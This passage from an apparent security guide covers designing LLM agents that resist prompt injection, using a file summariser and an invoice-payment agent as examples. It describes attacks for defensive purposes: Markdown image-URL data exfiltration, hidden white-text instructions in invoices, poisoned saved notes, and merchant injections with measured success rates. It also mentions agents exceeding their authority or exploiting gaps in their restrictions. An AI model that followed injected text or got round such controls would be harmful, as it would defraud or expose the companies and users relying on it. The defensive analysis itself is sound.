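Many actions are reversible only for a while. Let *W* be the time before the harm becomes permanent, *D* the time until someone notices and *R* the time needed to fix it. The company can undo the action only if

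*D* + *R* < *W*

Suppose the agent books a needless repair, and the company has two days to cancel without a fee. If staff check new bookings once a week instead of every morning, they will often miss that deadline. Backups, too, help only if someone notices the problem before the company deletes the copies it needs. In the Instagram attacks, about 44 days passed before Meta discovered the flaw. By then, a company that kept backups for 30 days would have lost every copy from before the first attack.

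A developer can increase *W* by moving deleted files to a holding folder or by sending payments the next day. The delay helps only if a person or a program checks the action before it takes effect. Better monitoring reduces *D*. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to perfect an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

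For a disclosure, *W* is close to zero, so any control has to work before the data leaves.

### Is a competent reviewer available?

Human review is necessary when an action could do serious harm, nobody could undo it in time, and no rule can separate the right actions from the wrong ones. An approval button adds little protection if nobody at the company has the knowledge and time to judge the action.

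The developer or operator should decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against leaving that decision to the agent. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. But agents that use the same model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

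### Estimating the expected loss

A company can compare controls by estimating how much each would save. In this illustrative example, an agent that can make payments reads 10,000 documents a month. One in 10,000 is hostile, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected monthly loss is

10,000 × (1/10,000) × 0.01 × $50,000 = $500

If software limits the loss from each attack to $200, the expected loss falls to

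10,000 × (1/10,000) × 0.01 × $200 = $2

A better model would need to cut the attack success rate from 1% to 0.004% to give the company the same benefit. Human review of every document, at half a minute each, would take about 83 hours a month. At any wage above $6 an hour, that would cost more than the $500 it could save.

An expected loss of $500 a month is an average. In most months the company would lose nothing, but about once every eight years it would lose $50,000, which a small company might not survive.

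The calculation also leaves out that an attacker whose first document works will send more. If 100 hostile documents arrive the next month and half succeed, the expected loss is $2.5 million without the cap and $10,000 with it. The company also needs a cap on the monthly total, because without one a fully hijacked agent could pay out $200 for each of the 10,000 documents, or $2 million.

Errors are also correlated, because the same model reads every document. The example implies 12 hostile documents a year. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the company has an 11% chance of losing money in a year and less than a 1% chance of losing it twice. But the 1% could be the chance that the model has a flaw that lets every attack succeed. The company would then have a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $600,000. The expected loss is $6,000 a year in both cases.

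Extra layers of protection may share a flaw. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if both tend to miss the same attacks.

Software can limit an agent's total payments to $200, but it can't limit the loss from a leaked secret. A thief who copies a customer database, for example, can use it for years. The company can't reliably estimate that loss, so it should first try to keep the database out of the agent's reach.

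### Assuming the agent is fully hijacked

The first two numbers that a company needs for the expected loss, the share of hostile documents and the attack success rate, are usually guesses. A developer can avoid both by assuming that an attacker already controls everything the model writes, and then listing what the attacker could do:

1. List every tool, account, folder and network address that the agent can use. Include anything it can change that another program later relies on, such as the cache in the Cline attack.
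2. For each one, write down the worst thing that an attacker could do with it, alone or together with the others.
3. Estimate the largest possible loss, how soon someone would notice and whether they could undo it.
4. Remove access or add limits until the company could accept everything left on the list.
5. Repeat the list on the assumption that the reviewer approves every request.

For the first design of the repairs agent, the list might look like this:

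| What a hijacked agent could do | Worst result | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Send door codes to a stranger | Burglaries in any of the buildings | Keep the codes in the booking system |
| Book needless repairs | A fee for every booking, without limit | Allow 20 bookings a day at up to $150 each, for a maximum of $3,000 a day |
| Save an injection in a tenant's file | Another agent obeys it later | Label the agent's notes as outsiders' text |
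| Tell a tenant with a gas leak to wait | Someone dies | Keep emergencies away from the agent |

The developer can then test the limits by replacing the model with a script that requests every harmful action on the list. The harness should refuse each one. This test doesn't require a successful injection, and the result doesn't change when the company switches to a new model. The developer does need to repeat it whenever someone adds a tool or widens a permission.

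The test does not measure how likely a hijacking is. If two designs allow the same losses, the company should prefer the one whose model resists attacks better.

### Government and standards guidance

Government agencies published several sets of advice on agents in 2026, for different readers.

| Guidance | Which agents it covers | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May, by the Australian Signals Directorate, the US agencies CISA and NSA, the NCSC and others | Agents based on language models, in government, critical infrastructure and industry | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and require human approval for high-impact actions |
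| NCSC interim advice, August | Agents with a lot of autonomy | Decide how much autonomy the agent needs, then choose controls to match the risk |
| Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, October | Highly capable agents in training or testing, and possibly in use | Limit access, monitor the agents, and prepare to stop them and report incidents |
| NIST identity tenets, October | Agents used by companies and consumers | Give each agent its own identity and minimal, temporary access |

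CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The incident practices are voluntary, and the other documents also give recommendations.

The May guidance is the most restrictive about what agents should do. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice. The NCSC also signed the May guidance, but its August advice allows for agents that work in live systems with little human involvement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC published that advice after several incidents and plans to replace it with formal guidance.

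The two approaches are closer in practice than they seem, because a task's risk depends partly on the agent's design. The repairs agent, for example, handles much less sensitive data if it can't read door codes. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is a sensible default for a company that hasn't done this analysis.

The agencies also differ on human review. The May guidance requires approval before any high-impact action. The NCSC distinguishes between approving actions beforehand, watching with the ability to intervene, and letting agents run without review. It wants human oversight for higher-risk work. NIST puts more stress on the weaknesses of approval. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes a NIST blog post, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), which warns of approval fatigue. It describes one alternative, a "flight plan", which is a set of actions that someone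 approves before the agent starts. Such a plan has the same limits as any fixed plan.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a later NIST post, covers agents' identity and permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the ten tenets call for keeping an agent's permissions separate from its decisions and recording its actions in a log the agent can't alter. Companies would apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, data and tools. NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet every tenet.

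NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) mainly addresses agents that exceed their authority without anyone telling them to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that harm from a prompt injection falls outside the agencies' definition of a control incident, because an attacker instructed the agent. The practices advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit gaps in their restrictions, and recommend single-use infrastructure and strict lists of network destinations. Those controls also limit a hijacked agent, but a company whose agent reads strangers' emails needs an incident plan that also covers prompt injections.

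The May guidance recommends material from OWASP, a project that catalogues software security risks, for working out how someone might attack an agent. The agencies warn that OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language models may miss attacks unique to agents, and they also refer readers to its newer list for agents. A developer can use a list of risks to help fill in the hijack test, but not to determine which losses a company could bear.

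In the US, NIST is preparing more detailed guidance. It is adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents.

All of these agencies want limits outside the model, as do Rittenhouse and Johnson in their guide for companies. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and the NCSC warns against relying on prompts. None of the guidance gives a threshold, such as an attack success rate or a maximum loss, at which an agent becomes safe enough to use, so each company has to set its own.

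### When not to deploy

A company shouldn't deploy an agent if the hijack test reveals a harm that the company can't accept or undo and that neither a fixed rule nor a competent reviewer can prevent. David C likewise thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection.

The repairs agent shouldn't handle gas leaks. Before any text reaches the agent, a web form could ask whether the tenant smells gas and show the emergency number if they do. This would be safer than having ordinary code add the number to every reply, because a hijacked agent could tell the tenant to ignore it. The company would also have to tell tenants not to report emergencies by email.

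In a May blog post republished by New Business, the NCSC advises against deploying an agent whose actions the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain. Before connecting an agent to real data, it says, organisations should decide who owns the agent, who approves its access and who can stop it. AI developers face the same choice about releasing models. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview was too large for a broad release, but expected wider release of similar models to become appropriate as defences improved.

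A company that refuses to deploy an agent also gives up its benefits, and Anthropic argues that this loss grows as agents become able to do more of people's work. A company can often keep part of the benefit by starting with a narrower agent. The repairs agent could draft bookings for a member of staff to make, and later make the cheapest ones itself. The NCSC suggests running agents only during office hours at first, when people are there to watch them, and adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

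Staff must also be able to stop the agent immediately. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and staff may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

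## A read-only summariser and a payment agent designed side by side

The five questions lead to very different designs for the two hypothetical agents, one that summarises files and one that pays suppliers' invoices. The summariser changes nothing, so its developer can remove almost every capability and still have a useful product. The payment agent has to move money, so its developer must prevent outsiders' text from determining where it goes.

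### The summariser, component by component

A user selects a file and asks for a summary. The harness then takes five steps:

1. It opens the file read-only and extracts the text in a sandbox without network access. The program that reads PDFs is ordinary software, and a hostile file may exploit a bug in it before the model reads anything.
2. It starts a new context that contains only the developer's fixed instructions and this one document. There is no earlier conversation, no other file and no saved memory.
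3. It sends the context to a model that has no tools. If the model writes something that looks like a tool call, the harness treats it as text.
4. It removes web addresses and invisible characters from the answer, cuts it to 2,000 characters and displays it as plain text.
5. It deletes the context.

If the model runs on another company's servers, the harness has to send the document there. The user's company must either accept this or run the model itself. The harness makes that one connection, and nothing the model writes can change its destination.

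Of the three properties in *Agents Rule of Two*, the summariser has untrusted input (A) and private data (B), but it can't change anything or communicate externally (C). This holds only if the program that displays the summary doesn't communicate externally either.

### How a read-only agent can leak

An agent with read-only tools can still leak data through the screen that shows its answer. Many chat programs convert Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into a web page. If the answer contains the notation for an image, the user's browser immediately requests that image from the address given. An injection can make the model write private text into the address, and the attacker's server then receives the text as part of the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this among the ways a customer service chatbot could leak a customer's data. A link can do the same, but only if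 the customer clicks it.

An address of 2,000 characters drawn from a set of 64 can hold 2,000 × log₂ 64 = 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes, enough for roughly 250 words of English. Even if an image address contains no private text, loading the image lets the attacker see when someone opened the summary and from which network. Some marketers use the same method to track who has read their emails.

With a plain-text display, the browser never requests the image. But the user may copy the summary into another program. Many messaging programs turn anything that looks like an address into a link, and some fetch a preview as soon as a user pastes one, so the harness removes addresses altogether. The user loses little, since the original document still has them.

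The context determines how much there is to leak. If an attacker wrote the whole document and the context contains nothing else of value, a leak would only send the attacker's own text back to them. The danger comes when private and hostile text share a context, which can happen in several ways:

- A user summarises a whole folder at once, and it contains both a stranger's CV and a list of salaries.
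- An attacker replies to an email thread, so the reply sits above confidential messages from colleagues.
- An outside lawyer adds comments to a private contract.

Starting a new context for each document helps only with the folder. The thread and the contract are single documents that mix both kinds of text, so in those cases the protection comes from the plain-text output.

Some users will want to compare two documents, which requires putting both in one context. The developer can reasonably allow this because data has no way to leave, but hidden text in one document could distort what the summary says about the other.

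A summary can also do harm later if, for example, the user pastes it into a support ticket that an agent with email access reads. An instruction copied from the document, which could do nothing in the summariser, might make that agent send files to a stranger. The harness should save each summary with the same labels as its source document, so that other agents treat it as untrusted and only the document's readers can open it.

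### The misleading summary

The remaining harm is a false or incomplete summary. For example, a landlord could hide an instruction in a lease for the model to leave out the clause that doubles the rent after a year. The summary would still read well, so the tenant might sign without knowing about the increase.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two measures that partly help. One is to have the model quote the passage that supports each statement, so that ordinary code can check that the quotation appears in the document. The other comes from a chatbot that answers questions about medicines only by highlighting passages of the official leaflet, so every word the patient reads comes from the leaflet.

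Neither measure shows when the summary has left something out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that someone could still manipulate the leaflet chatbot into not highlighting a warning about who shouldn't take the medicine. For a familiar kind of document, such as a lease, the developer could add a search for words such as "increase", "renewal" and "penalty", and always show the passages that contain them. A landlord who knew the list could choose other words, so a tenant should still read the lease before signing it.

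### The payment agent, component by component

Suppose a company has 40 regular suppliers and usually places a purchase order before it buys anything. Its payment agent has these parts:

| Component | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The invoice file | Store the file and give it an internal number |
| Quarantined model | The text of the invoice | Fill in a fixed set of fields |
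| Matching code | Those fields, purchase orders, delivery records and the supplier register | Pass the invoice or hold it |
| Planning model | Amounts, dates, internal numbers and the result of the match | Propose a payment, hold the invoice or ask staff |
| Payment service | The stored records and the supplier register | Instruct the bank |
| Approval screen | The payment service's record | Collect a person's decision |
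| Log | Reports from the other components | Add entries |

The quarantined model extracts the order number, invoice number, date, currency, amount in cents and the bank account printed on the invoice. Code checks the format of each field. Some suppliers put letters in their invoice numbers, so the harness keeps that field in a variable that the planning model can't read.

**Matching.** Ordinary code looks up the purchase order and requires that

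amount ≤ value of goods received − amount already paid on the order

An employee decided what to buy and at what price before the invoice arrived, so the invoice can only claim a debt that the company's own records already support.

**Payee.** The service identifies the supplier from the order and takes the supplier's bank account from a verified register, never from the invoice. It uses the account number on the invoice only to check for a mismatch with the register. If the two differ, the code holds the invoice and alerts staff. Text from an outsider can therefore stop a payment but can't redirect it.

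The register is now the best target for an attacker, so changing it has to be difficult. Before any change, an employee calls the supplier on the phone number already on file, never one from the email or invoice that asked for the change. A colleague then confirms the new details. No part of the agent can write to the register, the orders or the delivery records, because the payment service relies on all three.

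The planning model has little left to decide. For routine invoices, a few lines of code could replace it, and many companies should probably use those instead. A planning model becomes useful in irregular cases, such as one invoice that covers three orders, because it can work out which records to look up.

A separate payment service holds the bank credentials, so neither model can read them. The only input it accepts from the planner is an invoice's internal number. It then looks up the order, amount and payee itself and repeats every check.

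### Caps, duplicates and approvals

The service makes payments of up to $1,000 without an approver if every check passes. Larger payments need one approver, and those above $10,000 need two. To stop someone from splitting a large bill into smaller ones, the service adds up all payments to the same supplier over the past seven days before it applies these thresholds. The first payment to a new or changed account always needs two approvers.

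The agent can also spend at most $3,000 a day without approval and $20,000 a day in total. With only a $2,000 daily limit on each of 40 suppliers, it could spend $80,000 a day, and each new supplier would add $2,000 without anyone approving a larger total. Dakota, a payment software company, handles this by refusing to add a payee to an agent's spending rule unless the rule also limits the total amount or the number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

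The service must check the total and reserve the money in a single step. Suppose it has already paid $15,000 today, and two requests for $4,800 arrive at the same moment. If it checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $19,800, so both go through and the day's total reaches $24,600.

To prevent duplicates, the service records the supplier and invoice number before it contacts the bank, and refuses another payment with the same pair. A second copy with a slightly different invoice number would pass this check but fail the match, because the order has no unpaid balance left. If the bank's reply is lost, the service checks the status of the original payment instead of sending a new one.

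The approval screen takes its information from the payment service, never from either model. It shows the supplier's name, the account in the register, the exact amount, the order and the original invoice. When a person approves, the system signs those details together with an expiry time. The service requires a new approval if any of them changes. The second approver uses a separate login and can't be the person who placed the order. Approvers still need time to read each request, so the company should set the thresholds to produce only a few a day.

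Each component sends records to a log that it can't alter. An entry includes a hash of the invoice file, the extracted fields, the result of each check, the names of the approvers and the bank's confirmation. The log lets staff trace a payment to its invoice and find out which control failed, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself.

If an attacker controlled everything both models wrote, payments could still go only to registered suppliers, for goods the company had received, and within the caps. The attacker could make the company pay a supplier too early or before the supplier had sent a proper invoice. They could also hold every invoice, leaving suppliers unpaid.

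### The rule that ties approval to amount and payee

European payment law already requires a similar link between an approval and a payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers strong customer authentication, in which customers prove who they are in at least two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. Under a rule called dynamic linking, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payment provider must tell the customer the amount and the payee and generate an authentication code specific to both. The provider may accept the code only for that amount and payee, so if malicious software changes $4,800 to $48,000 after the customer approves, the code no longer matches the payment. The UK has the same rule in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods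 of Communication*.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical solution. According to the regulation's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018), providers may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or similar cryptographic methods. The payment agent's signed approval applies the same idea inside the company, before the bank's own checks. The company shouldn't rely on the bank alone, because the rule applies only where the provider uses strong customer authentication.

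Companies often pay many invoices at once. In an answer about such batches, the EBA cites the requirement that the code be specific to the total amount and the payees. The requirement doesn't mention individual amounts. If a batch contains $9,000 for one supplier and $100 for another, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees. A dishonest supplier owed $100 could profit from the swap, so the payment agent's approval should cover each payee together with its amount.

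Dynamic linking also doesn't establish that the payee is correct. If an employee copies an attacker's account number from an invoice and approves the payment, the code will correctly match the attacker's account. Only the register, backed by a telephone call, can prevent that.

### Signed mandates and limited tokens

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 for agents that shop on a person's behalf. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, will continue developing AP2, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can feasibly prevent prompt injection and treats every model and agent as a potential attacker.

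AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and a Payment Mandate covers the payment for it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they work when the user is present:

1. The merchant signs a record of the cart and its price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, and each includes a hash of the merchant's record.
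3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the mandates to the user and obtains approval and a signature.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and then takes the money.

A thief can use a stolen card number at many shops. A token tied to one cart is much less useful to a thief, because the cart fixes the merchant and the price, and the processor must reject the token for any other purchase. Such a token is also better than having a credential broker add a reusable secret to whatever request the agent makes.

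If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs the final mandates itself. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, which correspond closely to those in the invoice design:

| Invoice design | AP2's limit or record |
|---|---|
| Supplier register | List of allowed payees |
| Cap on one payment | Amount range |
| Cap on total spending | Budget, checked against everything spent so far |
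| Match with a purchase order | Reference to the approved checkout |
| Expiry of an approval | Expiry time and permitted payment dates |
| Log | Signed receipts from the merchant and the payment processor |

Developers have to check which unit an amount limit uses. The document defines the limits of an amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50. A system that read 20,000 cents as dollars would turn a $200 limit into a $20,000 one.

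AP2 also tells the agent not to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it doesn't pay twice. Since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, other software has to enforce this rule as well. In the invoice design, the payment service enforces it.

AP2's first version supports card payments, and bank transfers are planned for later. A company that pays invoices by bank transfer may therefore have to copy AP2's structure instead of using the protocol itself.

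### What researchers found in AP2

A signature proves that someone authorised a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record describes what the user wanted. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) made this point about AP2's first version, which gave strong guarantees about what the system executed but didn't constrain how the agent reached its decision.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate*. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. In a marketplace, for example, the user may approve a payment to the marketplace while a seller the user never sees supplies the item and the price. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own test system, and their ratings assume that the developer has added no further protection. The catalogue is therefore more useful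 as a checklist than as an estimate of how often AP2 would fail.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured three kinds of attack that a merchant could carry out through product descriptions. They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run by default.

| Effect on the shopping agent | Success rate | Their proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
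| It looks up another user's payment details | 90% | Ties each lookup to the session that requested it |
| It builds a cart that differs from what the user saw | 56% | Compares the cart with the merchant's listing |
| It chooses a more expensive product because of a factual claim | 73.3% | Asks the user to confirm the extra spending |

The defence blocked the improper lookups and the mismatched carts without false alarms. The expensive product is harder to block because the cart matches the listing, so code has nothing to reject. The factual claim worked on all 17 Google models tested, but on a model from another company it worked only 1.2% of the time.

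The sample agent for users who are present sets no limits in its mandates, so these rates don't describe a well-configured deployment. But a $200 limit wouldn't stop an agent from choosing a $180 product over an equally good one for $120. The invoice design avoids most of this problem because an employee has already chosen the product and the price. The problem would return if the company also let the agent choose what to order.

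### One altered invoice in both designs

Northgate Packaging, a hypothetical supplier, has delivered 400 boxes at $12 each under purchase order 7318, so the company owes it $4,800. An attacker who has broken into Northgate's email copies the real invoice, replaces the account number and sends the copy from Northgate's address. The attacker also adds, in white text on the white page, that the company's finance team has confirmed the new account and that payment is urgent.

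An employee first gives the invoice to the summariser:

1. The harness extracts the text, including the white text that the employee can't see.
2. The model reads it in a new context. Assume that the hidden text fools it.
3. The summary states that Northgate wants $4,800 in a new account, which finance has confirmed. If the attacker also planted an image address, the harness removes it and no request goes out.
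4. The harness deletes the context, so the invoice can't affect the next summary.

No data has leaked and the summariser has paid nobody, but the attacker still gets $4,800 if the employee believes the summary and pays by hand. The company therefore has to apply the agent's rule to people too, and let nobody take a payee from an invoice or a summary.

The payment agent handles the same file differently:

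1. The intake component stores the file and gives it an internal number.
2. The quarantined model extracts order 7318, an amount of $4,800 and the attacker's account number. No field exists for the claim that finance has confirmed the account, so the claim goes no further.
3. The matching code finds that all 400 boxes have arrived and that the company has paid nothing on the order, so the amount passes.
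4. The code looks up Northgate in the register, finds a different account number, holds the invoice and alerts staff.
5. An employee calls Northgate on the number in the register. Northgate hasn't changed banks, and it learns that someone has broken into its email.
6. Northgate confirms that it is owed the $4,800, and the employee releases the invoice. The payment service asks one person to approve $4,800 to the account in the register, and then pays it.
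7. If the genuine invoice arrives later, the service finds its number among those already paid and refuses to pay again.

A cleverer attacker could avoid the alert by using hidden text to tell the quarantined model to report Northgate's real account number, which appears on the genuine invoice. The invoice would then pass every check, and the service would still pay Northgate. Comparing account numbers only provides a warning. The money is safe because the service always takes the payee from the register.

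| | Summariser | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | A and B | A, B and C, with fixed checks and human approval |
| Who reads the outsider's text | One model without tools | One quarantined model without tools |
| Credentials | None | Held by the payment service |
| Main protection | Data has no way out | The invoice can't choose the payee |
| What people do | Check important facts in the original | Approve larger payments and verify new accounts |
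| If an attacker controls the models | False summaries | Badly timed or withheld payments to real suppliers |
| The altered invoice | The summary may repeat the lie | Staff discover the fraud, or Northgate gets the money |
| Main cost in useful work | No follow-up questions or saved memory | Staff must handle invoices that don't match an order |

### Fraud that still passes

An attacker could target the register instead of the invoice by writing from Northgate's email account a month earlier and asking the company to update Northgate's bank details. If an employee skips the telephone call and a colleague confirms the change without checking, Northgate's next genuine invoice will match its order, its delivery and the register. Two people may then approve the payment on screens that accurately show the destination account, which is the attacker's.

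A plausible false invoice can also pass if it stays within the company's exceptions. Few companies place a purchase order for every small purchase, so suppose this one lets registered suppliers bill up to $200 a month without one. A fraudster who gets a fake cleaning firm onto the register could send an invoice for $180 every month and collect $2,160 a year. Each invoice would be properly formatted, below the limit and payable to a registered account.

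Real suppliers can overcharge in the same way. Many companies accept an invoice slightly above the order, to allow for delivery costs. With a tolerance of 2%, Northgate could bill $4,896 for its boxes every time. If the company spends $2 million a year on orders, its suppliers could take up to $40,000 a year that it doesn't owe. A supplier could also deliver thinner boxes than promised, which a record of 400 boxes received wouldn't show.

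An employee who can add a supplier, place an order and record a delivery can create all the evidence the service needs. The company has to divide those jobs among different people, as it would without an agent.

The caps limit these losses but don't detect them. If staff review automatic payments once a week, a fraud that exploits the exceptions could take at most $15,000 ($3,000 on each of five working days) before anyone looks. Staff could also check a random 5% of automatic payments in detail. Their chance of picking at least one of the fake cleaning firm's 12 invoices in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. To discover the fraud, they would then still have to ask whether anyone had cleaned the office.
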